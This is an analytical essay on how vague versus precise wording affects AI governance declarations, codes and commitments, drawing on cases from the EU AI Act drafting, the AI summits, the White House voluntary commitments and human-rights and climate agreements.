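The host of a summit needs a signed text by the closing day, and journalists will count the signatures. Any trouble from a vague clause comes a year or two later, when another country is in charge. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the AI summits have no secretariat and no way to track progress from one meeting to the next. A host therefore gets credit for the text but seldom has to answer for it.

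Companies have a legal reason to prefer loose wording, because even a voluntary commitment can create liability if its wording is precise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. A lawyer who sees a possible lawsuit in "we will delete recordings within 30 days" will suggest "we handle recordings responsibly" instead.

Governments use vague wording to avoid political disputes at home. A minister who commits to a deadline may need money from the finance ministry, a vote in parliament and the consent of a rival department. A phrase such as "appropriate oversight" lets the industry ministry keep believing that existing law is enough while the justice ministry prepares a bill.

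Campaigners usually lose from loose wording, but not always. A government that has signed a sentence about human rights has at least accepted that the subject belongs on the agenda, and campaigners can quote the sentence back at it. How much this helps them depends on what happens afterwards, as three European cases between 2018 and 2025 show.

### The EU expert group and its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 23 company employees among its 52 members, or 26 industry members if lobbying associations are included. Four members were ethics experts, and ten came from consumer protection and civil rights organisations.

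Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens on their behaviour, identifying people automatically by their faces, and systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". The final guidelines contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable". They refer to "concerns" and "tensions", and say that developers should weigh these and record the trade-offs.

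The group's published texts give a somewhat different picture. Its December 2018 draft had a section on critical concerns that covered the same subjects and asked for public comments because the members had not agreed. The final version, in April 2019, kept identification, hidden AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as examples of concerns. It also advised developers not to go ahead with a system in its existing form if they could find no ethically acceptable trade-off, and it treated human dignity as not open to trade-offs. Metzinger (2019) acknowledged in slides for the European Parliament that situations without an acceptable trade-off can arise, but he still wanted a list of red lines. Under the guidelines, the developer decides whether its system has reached such a point, whereas a red line against citizen scoring would have settled that case in advance.

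Pressure also came from outside industry. Metzinger and others had written a passage on long-term risks, such as systems intelligent enough to escape human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote, which records that some members took such risks seriously and "many others" thought them unrealistic. The footnote doesn't give the number of members on each side, but readers can at least see that they disagreed.

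The people who describe this softening all lost the argument. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not keep, shares his disappointment. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, blamed the head of the lobbying group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Their account of who pushed hardest is therefore one-sided, although anyone can check that the words were removed. Even so, in an extract published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on its subject.

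Metzinger's larger charge was "ethics washing", meaning that companies prolong a debate on ethics in order to postpone laws. Later events partly contradict him. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not apply to military systems. So three of the four subjects on Metzinger's list were covered by binding law, with exceptions, about five years after the group had declined to call them red lines.

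It is hard to say whether the guidelines sped this up or slowed it down. The Act's preamble refers to them, so the legislators used them. But the expert group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, and Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports that the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 disappointed many of the group's members, who found it too vague. Legislation followed the loose text because there was a Commission with the power to propose laws and a parliament that wanted them, and most forums have neither.

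### Two refusals in Paris

Loose wording does not reliably win signatures. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 included among its priorities making AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not.

The main evidence for the American reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech there. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase Brookings also quotes. The words "inclusive and sustainable" in the statement's title were awkward for an administration that was removing diversity and climate goals from federal policy. The United States objected to the direction of the text, so vaguer verbs would not have resolved the objection.

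Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing, in effect that the text was too vague. A government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security.

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that its concern about security was real. There is more reason to doubt its objection about clarity. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit, whose declaration was no clearer, and a year after Paris it endorsed the New Delhi declaration along with the rest of the G7, according to Brookings. Hickok and colleagues note that the New Delhi text has no mechanism for tracking whether governments keep their commitments, so it offers little practical clarity either. Some observers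 thought Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, though the prime minister's spokesperson denied knowing the American position. Publishing the wording it would have accepted would have been the simplest way for the government to show that clarity was the problem, but it did not do so.

The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings suggests that its references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks made this possible. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, which is consistent with the endorsement only if the declaration is not a form of governance.

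Yet the Paris statement was not binding either, so the softness of the New Delhi text can't be the whole explanation. The subject had also changed. The New Delhi declaration was about spreading AI, and Kratsios was there to promote American chips, cloud services and models to governments that wanted their own AI systems. If the new subject appealed to the United States, it might have accepted even a firmer text. Negotiators could test this by offering it a commitment with a deadline on something it wants, such as common technical standards for exports.

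### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is as vague as "promptly" in the workshop's draft. The legislators left the wording vague partly because the Act provided for a code of practice that would make it more specific. Companies may sign the code to show that they are complying.

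In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments signed up to comment on each draft, in writing and in four working groups. They had no vote, so a single objection could not block a clause. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

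On incidents, the final code replaces the Act's phrase with deadlines that run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These clauses would score 3 on the specificity scale. They specify who reports what, and by when. The AI Office receives the reports and can check whether they arrive on time, but the public can't because the reports are confidential.

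Other parts became looser during drafting. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory would have to assess. The third draft moved it to an optional list, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It partly reversed the earlier change by also requiring companies to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a company has some discretion over whether discrimination by its model counts as a risk on the same scale.

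The code also leaves the most important threshold to the companies. Each signatory must define in advance which levels of risk it considers acceptable, then show that its model stays within them. It must publish a summary of its safety framework only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, which gives a reluctant company room to argue that it need not publish. The drafters were exact about procedure, where deadlines can be set in days, but much less exact about how safe a model has to be, because there was no agreed way to measure that.

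The code's precise wording deterred few companies from signing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about twenty others accepted the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. The Act bound the signatories in any case, and a company that stayed out would have had to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules, much as an American agency can when a negotiated rulemaking breaks down.

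The EU AI Act's "without undue delay" is probably the best example in AI policy of loose wording that worked. The legislators could not have settled the four deadlines during the final negotiations of December 2023, and the phrase let them pass the law. But they also named who would finish the text, set a date, and kept a power to act if the text wasn't finished by then.

### Agreeing without agreeing on why

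The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known theoretical defence of leaving things unsaid in a 1995 article on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle a practical question without agreeing on the reasons for the answer. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because animals have rights, another because the species may yield a medicine, and a third because God created it. They can all support the same law without giving up their beliefs, but might never pass one if they had to agree on a theory first.

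The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s is the usual example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people from opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

This is a strong argument, but it supports a different practice from the one AI forums usually follow. Sunstein was mainly interested in people who agree on a particular result and leave the general principle open. The workshop could do that by agreeing on "within 15 days" without stating the reasons for it. The campaigners want the deadline so that the public gets a warning, the companies so that rumours do not spread, and an insurer so that it can set premiums.

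Everybody accepts the principle that AI should be transparent but leaves open what follows from it. Sunstein noted that people who write constitutions often rely on such agreements, as when they guarantee freedom of speech without listing what speech is covered. Unlike a summit declaration, though, a constitution has courts to work out the consequences.

The United Nations had a standing commission whose task was to turn the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into treaties. Governments adopted the two main ones in 1966, 18 years after the declaration, and they took effect in 1976. A general text can therefore lead to binding rules, but in this case that took 28 years and a body assigned to the work.

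#### Applying the idea to AI

Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. Charlotte Stix was coordinating the EU's expert group when they wrote it, though she states that she used no information from inside the group. The paper addresses a split between researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more capable future systems. The same split had reduced Metzinger's passage to a footnote, but the paper does not discuss that episode.

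They argue that the two camps could support the same policies for different reasons. Both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that criminals could misuse, one because of fraud and disinformation today, the other to build the habits that laboratories will need when their systems become dangerous. Both might support rules against covert manipulation by AI, one to protect people's privacy and autonomy now, the other to stop a future regime from fixing its values in place permanently.

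Stix and Maas would set a disagreement aside in this way only if it looks intractable, because nobody will resolve it soon or because time is short, and the practical problem is urgent. They argue for unity using three historical examples. In one, scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In another, public quarrels among nanotechnologists in the early 2000s may have weakened their influence. Three hand-picked examples can't show that united communities generally do better, and Stix and Maas present them only as lessons that may transfer.

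They acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it can break down suddenly when circumstances change, because nobody knows how far the other side's support extended. It is a "stopgap", and adopting it too early may cut short a conversation that would have led to something better. They warn most sharply that signatories may think they have agreed on a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, when they have only agreed that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". That would be a "worst-of-both-worlds" result, since it discourages people from arguing about their principles and still gives them no policy.

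So even the main advocates of loose agreement on AI want the actions to be concrete and only the reasons to stay open. A convener could put all the justifications in a separate annex, where each group signs its own, and hold the vote on the clauses alone. The annex would also help with sudden breakdown. If the companies had written that they accepted 15 days because they expected fewer than twenty reports a year, everyone would know to reopen the clause when there were two hundred.

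#### When openness holds a group together

Some coalitions depend on a vague goal as well as on vague reasons. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) collects arguments from law, sociology and other fields that ambiguity is often useful. The paper is about language models that settle the meaning of contested words too quickly, but human drafters can also cause one of the harms it lists, "coalition fracture". People who work together under a vague term may fall out when somebody fixes its meaning. The paper's example is machine-learning tools that force policymakers to choose one explicit objective where several had coexisted.

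Another argument for loose wording draws on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's discussion of traffic. Where planners remove some road markings and signals, drivers may slow down and have fewer accidents because they have to watch the people around them instead of relying on the rules. Similarly, an AI company that must act "responsibly" has to think about each case, while one with a checklist may stop thinking once it has ticked every box.

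Precise rules do have that drawback. But a driver who misjudges a shared street may hit somebody in front of witnesses, and so has a strong reason to take care. A company that reads "responsibly" in its own favour may face no consequences, and often nobody outside will notice. The traffic argument supports open wording where people can see and object to one another's conduct, as members of a professional body might. It is much weaker for a declaration whose signatories don't meet again.

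### Keeping up with the technology

A precise rule can go out of date. If a law covers models trained with more than a fixed number of computing operations, a company may later build an equally dangerous model with fewer, and the law won't cover it. A rule about "models that can help a beginner make a chemical weapon" would apply however the model was trained.

Canfil (2021), in *Convergent Flexibility*, tested a version of the case for loose wording in international law. He commissioned 450 trained legal professionals to write opinions in a randomised trial that varied how new the technology was, how precise the law was and what political incentives applied. Canfil argues that trying to remove ambiguity, which lawyers have long thought essential to compliance, can make a law harder to apply to new technology.

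He does not defend all loose wording, however. He distinguishes convergent flexibility, which tends to lead people to the same reading even when their interests conflict, from divergent flexibility, which leads to disputes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's coverage of novichok, a family of nerve agents he studied, shows how a broad term can be convergent. The treaty's lists of named chemicals did not include novichok agents until governments amended them in 2019. But the treaty also defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical that someone intends for a prohibited purpose, and few people could honestly claim that a nerve agent made for assassinations fell outside that definition.

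In AI policy, "models that can help a beginner to make a chemical weapon" is probably convergent, since specialists could test a model and mostly agree. "Trustworthy AI" is divergent, because a company and a trade union may test the same hiring system and sincerely reach opposite conclusions. Drafters can find out which kind of term they have by asking the people in the room to judge a few cases, as in the exercise with hospital incidents. If the answers mostly agree, the term can stay broad.

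The experiment is good evidence about lawyers, who share training and methods of interpretation. Engineers, ministers and campaigners share much less, so at a workshop they could still disagree about a term that lawyers read the same way. Canfil also studied treaties that states had already accepted as law and that had an organisation to administer them.

Legislators can sometimes set a specific number and still keep flexibility. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission may change the figure, and may designate a model below it that is just as capable. Companies know the current threshold, and the rule can change as the technology does. Forums without that power could write in an expiry date instead: "These thresholds lapse on 31 December 2028 unless the signatories renew them." Flexibility depends on who can revise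 a text, and a declaration that nobody is responsible for revising goes out of date whether its wording is loose or precise.

### What Bletchley made possible

Defenders of the AI summits often argue that the Bletchley declaration needed general wording to get everybody to take part, and that firmer institutions followed. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe the declaration as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The two countries probably would not have agreed in 2023 on a measure such as compulsory testing of models before release.

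Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes, and others followed. Brookings reports that the American one, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes an international network of these institutes. The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley.

The order of events weakens the claim, though. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened, and it grew out of a taskforce the government had created earlier that year. The American government announced its institute on the first day of the summit. Neither could have resulted from the declaration. The summit probably hurried both along, because ministers like to have something to announce, but it might have done so with no declaration, or with a blunter one that fewer countries signed.

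The network and the report are the most likely effects of the declaration itself, since both needed many governments to accept that advanced AI was a proper subject for joint scientific work. The declaration contains that idea, and China's signature made it harder to dismiss the subject as a Western worry. How much the declaration contributed remains a matter of judgement, because no one can know what would have happened in 2023 without it. It seems fair to say that the meeting mattered a good deal and that the vague sentences mattered mainly because they helped bring governments in.

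Loose wording is harder to defend at later summits, because someone has to be in a position to take the next step after a loose text. Hickok and colleagues point out that even the hosts come forward unpredictably. Switzerland, for example, was confirmed as the 2027 host only at the New Delhi meeting.

### An agreement with no text

The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 are about as loose as such statements can be. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no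 written statement released after the talks.

The public therefore has only Bessent's words, and he put the agreement in three ways in one interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

| Bessent's wording | What it would rule out |
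|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Any automatic decision, including a ship's defence system that fires at an incoming missile by itself |
| "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Automatic control at any point in a major action, but not in a minor one |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | An automatic start to a major operation, but not automatic choice of targets once a general has ordered it |

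Suppose a general approves an air campaign on Monday and an AI system selects and strikes targets until Friday without asking anyone. That breaks the first wording, almost certainly breaks the second and satisfies the third. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The two governments have done better than this before. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, an agreement that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists among encouraging signs from Beijing. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting state the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No one verifies compliance, and outsiders can't inspect a command system, but the commitment covers one kind of decision,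 and neither government can deny having put it in writing.

There is still a case for the spoken version. Neither army would let the other examine its software, so a precise treaty might be impossible to verify. Trump had just spoken against regulation and would have found it awkward to sign a rule. Talking about the subject may help officers on both sides to raise it later, and an informal understanding can be a first step when trust is low. The two governments had already taken some steps towards regular contact. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that they would hold talks on AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported a further agreement in September.

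For the Shenzhen understanding to have practical effect, the Chinese government would first have to confirm it in its own words. The officials in the dialogue would then need to choose one of Bessent's three versions, or write a fourth, and define what counts as a "major" action and what a human has to do to be "involved". Each military could then publish an order putting it into effect. The American order could build on an existing Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but officials would have to replace the word "appropriate". The first step requires only a single sentence that appears in both governments' accounts. It could come within weeks, since Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

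## What loose wording costs after the event

Loose wording can win signatures that firmer wording would lose, but it may also lead signatories to do less afterwards. That effect is hard to measure, because negotiators tend to write firmly about easy things and loosely about difficult ones. The governments at Bletchley promised to meet again in 2024, and they did. They also resolved to work for AI that is "trustworthy", and few people would say they have achieved it. The wording may explain the difference, but making AI trustworthy is also much harder than holding a meeting.

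To separate the two explanations, researchers need a text whose firm provisions are no easier to carry out than its loose ones. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) found one in the field of human rights.

### An agreement written in three days

Under the Paris Principles, every country should set up a national human rights institution, an independent public body that can investigate abuses, advise on laws and, in most countries, hear complaints. A UN workshop in Paris produced the principles in October 1991. Its organisers had wanted existing institutions to cooperate more, and few people expected a formal text. Many governments stayed away, and fifty people from 35 countries attended. For two days they described how their own institutions worked, while four people from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines wrote a draft behind the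 scenes. The meeting adopted it unanimously on the third day, without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1993, unchanged and without a vote, and some observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

Governments therefore had almost no chance to soften the parts they disliked. Whether a provision got firm or loose wording depended largely on who attended. Latin American countries typically had an ombudsman, a single official who investigates complaints, but hardly any of these officials were there. Features typical of their offices got loose wording or were left out. An assistant to the Australian commissioner recalled that "we literally did not know that the Spanish Defensor del Pueblo existed".

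Linos and Pegram listed 22 features that help such an institution to be independent or powerful, and had law students check which of them appeared in the founding documents of institutions in 107 countries. They called a feature's wording firm if it was precise, with no options or conditions, and flexible if it was vague, optional or conditional. A second scholar sorted the features separately and agreed on 21 of the 22. The researchers then looked for signs that the firm features had been easier to adopt in the first place:

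| | Firm wording (8 features) | Flexible wording (9) | Not in the Principles (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of earlier institutions that had the feature | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Controversy at the Paris meeting (score) | 0.63 | 0.67 | Not discussed |
| Difficulty, rated by experts from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Importance, rated by experts from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The firm and flexible features look much alike, except that experts thought the firm ones somewhat more important. That could have helped the firm features spread, although the researchers got similar results after allowing for it. They also ran the survey about twenty years after the meeting, when the Principles may already have shaped the experts' opinions.

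### What governments copied

Among countries that set up an institution after the Paris meeting, a feature had a 55 per cent chance of being included if the Principles left it out and a 74 per cent chance if they worded it firmly. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with leaving the feature out. Linos and Pegram's summary for Good Authority, a political science site, is easy to misread as giving 55 per cent as the rate before the Principles. The gap between omitted and firmly worded features was wider in authoritarian states (42 against 81 per cent) than in democracies (60 against 73).

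They also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting, and estimated the chance that each would have a given feature:

| | Before Paris | After Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, all countries | 65% | 78% |
| Flexible wording, all countries | 65% | 58% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

In democracies the figure for flexible features barely changed, from 65 to 64 per cent, but authoritarian governments included these features less often than before anyone recommended them. Linos and Pegram suggest that such governments wanted to look respectable but feared a strong watchdog, so they adopted the firm features and left out more of the flexible ones.

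A company could respond in the same way. Suppose the companies at the invented workshop sign a statement saying they "will report serious incidents within 15 days" and "should investigate causes thoroughly". One company has three safety staff who investigate incidents and two who write reports. It then moves two investigators to report-writing, because outsiders will notice a late report but not a shallow investigation. The company keeps its promise to report on time but understands its incidents less well.

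The comparison over time is weaker evidence than the comparison between features, because different countries founded institutions in the two periods. The researchers call it tentative. It also rests on few cases. Judging by their country counts, only about nine of the 30 authoritarian states in the analysis had founded an institution before Paris.

### Chile's missing power

Chile set up its institution in 2009, after years of delay by conservatives who worried that it would reopen the history of the Pinochet dictatorship. The body could not receive complaints from individuals. Robert Garretón, the UN human rights representative for the region, objected that it would be the only one in Latin America without that power. Even before 1991, about 94 per cent of institutions had it. But the Principles say only that an institution "may" hear complaints, and Antonio Viera-Gallo, a minister, told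 the legislature that the power was therefore not indispensable under the Principles.

Chile did adopt several firm features that were rare in earlier Latin American institutions, including seats for civil society and a duty to work with international organisations. Its president boasted that the law strictly followed the Principles. Human rights campaigners argued against a strict reading of the Principles because the regional custom offered citizens more.

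Linos and Pegram picked Chile because it had a strong regional model to copy, so they expected the Principles to matter less there. They report a similar pattern in Uruguay. Two countries can't show how often ministers use soft wording as an excuse, but the Chilean debate shows how the excuse works, since campaigners can't accuse a government of breaking a provision that says "may".

### How far the finding carries

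In this study, the difference between "shall" and "may" matters more than the difference between an exact number and a vague adjective. One of the firm provisions gives institutions as broad a mandate "as possible", and no outsider could say how broad that is. The provision on complaints is clear about the power but makes it optional. The study is therefore good evidence that a provision loses its effect when governments may ignore it, but less direct evidence about deadlines and thresholds. "Companies should report incidents promptly" has both problems, because "should" makes reporting optional and "promptly" sets no exact deadline.

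Grading also helped the firm wording take effect. A network of the institutions graded its members, and those with every firmly worded feature got an A. The grade brought no money, only status and speaking rights in some UN bodies, but it gave campaigners something simple to quote. The same wording might have a smaller effect in an AI declaration that nobody grades.

The study measures what governments wrote into founding documents, and a government can grant a power on paper but obstruct it in practice. However, experts surveyed by Linos and Pegram rated institutions with more of the 22 features as more effective, including in authoritarian states. Linos and Pegram also found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China would have set up institutions sooner if the Principles had been worded less firmly, which gives some support to the diplomats' case for ambiguity.

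### Sixteen companies and the White House

Nobody has run a comparable test on an AI text. The closest study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the American government in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Several of these companies made further promises at the Seoul summit.

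The White House text was three pages long and contained no test of whether a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore took 30 phrases from it word for word and wrote a pass-or-fail criterion for each. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". A company passed on this promise if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers searched only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

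Two scorers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and phrase and agreed on 363, or 76 per cent. This is moderate agreement, since about half the marks were passes and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the commitments as a main reason for the disagreements, along with the uneven detail in company documents.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

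| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and still got credit |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | It includes promises to "advance" privacy and "protect" children |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 passed one item by belonging to the same government consortium |
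| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the text lists |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company passed the item on helping citizens to understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The study's abstract gives 17 per cent for the commitment on model weights, but the detailed results give 23 per cent. The gap is due to Palantir, a data analysis company, which the paper's introduction lists among the companies with zero but the detailed table gives full marks.

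#### How a vague promise can score well

Scores in this study may depend on how demanding each promise was, and some promises may have been so loose that almost anything would satisfy them. Twelve of the 16 companies passed the item on advancing AI safety research, and at least ten passed each of the items on advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta passed the item on children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Only two companies passed the item on attacking their own models, whose text lists specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

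Vague phrases did not always score well, however. The phrase about trust and safety teams is as loose as the one about children, yet only Google and Inflection passed, because the researchers used a stricter criterion for it. If they had asked only whether a company had such a team, more companies would probably have passed. *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* describes Poole and Elstub's measurability scale, on which a promise to "advance privacy" would come closest to "impossible" to check. Any score for such a promise reflects the scorer's criterion at least as much as the company.

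A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word either. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, so a zero on any other commitment means the search found no adequate document. For security reasons, a company might not disclose an excellent programme for catching insiders who steal model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for every item on weights, at least one company had published something.

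A pass doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023. Companies that signed in July averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

The July text also had a gap in its scope that clearer verbs would not have closed. It covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. A company whose models had not overtaken GPT-4 could argue that the commitments did not yet apply to it. The September version instead compared each company's new models with its own best one.

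Some companies have judged their own compliance. Meta counted publishing information about its models as keeping the promise to share information. The researchers disagreed, because they read the promise as covering more than what a company makes public. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems. Neither claim is plainly false, because the White House never wrote down what would count as keeping the promises.

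### What authorities do with recommendations

Research on citizens' participation complicates the idea that texts have no effect mainly because of loose wording. If that were so, precise recommendations should do much better than vague ones.

In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) studied why Spanish local authorities accept some proposals and reject or change others. Their data, described by Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, cover 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 municipalities. Authorities were more likely to carry out proposals that cost little, attracted outside money, had officials' support and did not challenge existing practice, but the number of proposals a process produced made no difference.

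None of those traits concerns wording. A council may adopt "encourage more walking" and refuse "close the centre to cars from March", even though only the second would let residents check what the council did. Researchers who compared only the success rates of vague and precise proposals could therefore conclude that vagueness works, when the vague proposals had asked for less. The result is also a reason not to judge a forum by how many of its recommendations the authorities adopt, because the easiest way to raise that number is to recommend what they already planned to do.

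A fairer comparison would match proposals of similar cost and difficulty, then rate how easy each is to check, as Poole and Elstub do. Vague proposals would still be hard to assess, because an authority could claim to have carried out "encourage more walking" after putting up a poster, and researchers would have to decide whether to accept that.

#### Eighty-one recommendations in Scotland

Scotland's Climate Assembly had 106 members, who met online over seven weekends between November 2020 and March 2021. They had to answer the broad question of how Scotland should change to tackle the climate emergency "in an effective and fair way". They produced 81 recommendations. In her master's thesis, *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, Einhauser (2025) compared each recommendation with government policy before and after the assembly to assess whether the government would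 have made the same decision anyway.

Of the 81 recommendations, 64 (79 per cent) were more ambitious than existing policy. She could not demonstrate that any of the 81 had affected policy. She was fairly sure that 62 had no effect, because the government had ignored or rejected them, was already doing what they proposed, or some of each. The effect of the other 19 was unclear. For example, the members wanted a network of libraries that lend out tools, and the government later set a target of more than 100. But a charity had been working on a similar proposal since late 2020, and one interviewee thought the government had already planned it.

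Einhauser offers six explanations, and wording is among the least well supported. She suggests that the government was hard to hold to account because the recommendations were vague and numerous, but she relies mainly on her own reading of them, supported by one interviewee who described the list as "quite a long shopping list". Font and colleagues' result counts against the claim that the number of recommendations mattered. She has better evidence that 36 of the 81 recommendations fell at least partly outside the Scottish government's powers. The government had also not asked for the assembly, which Parliament had required by law, and some of the officials who had to deal with it wanted nothing to do with it.

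Precise recommendations had no demonstrable effect either. One was that building regulations should require all new homes to meet the Passivhaus standard, an established limit on a building's energy use, or a Scottish equivalent. Anyone could check whether the regulations had changed. In France, by contrast, the president had promised in advance to act on the citizens' proposals, and the authorities carried out a fifth of them in full. Precise recommendations seem to need someone who is willing to act on them, or who at least has to explain a refusal.

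Vague wording made the Scottish recommendations harder to evaluate. Einhauser often could not tell whether a recommendation went further than existing policy, because the policy was more specific. But the assembly may have had some influence that did not depend on its wording. A Green Party representative who had helped to oversee it told her that it had strengthened the party's position in negotiating a power-sharing deal with the Scottish National Party in 2021. The representative, like most of the six people she interviewed, had a stake in the assembly's reputation.

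### Whether vagueness wins ratifications

Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, studied five environmental treaties and concluded that vagueness discourages countries from joining. This challenges defenders of loose wording who accept much of the above but argue that a weak text with many members is better than a strong one with few.

They marked each treaty from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including numerical targets, reporting and sanctions. The totals were 10 out of 12 each for the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols, 5 for the Paris climate agreement, and 4 each for the UN climate convention and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. In data from 1980 to 2018, they found that vaguer treaties were less likely to be ratified and were associated with somewhat higher carbon dioxide emissions.

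The test can't support the conclusion. The researchers gave each country its own vagueness figure by multiplying a treaty's vagueness by 1 if the country had ratified it and by 0 if it had not. They then used that figure to explain whether the country had ratified, even though they had calculated it from ratification. The test also covered only five treaties, and almost every country eventually joined all of them.

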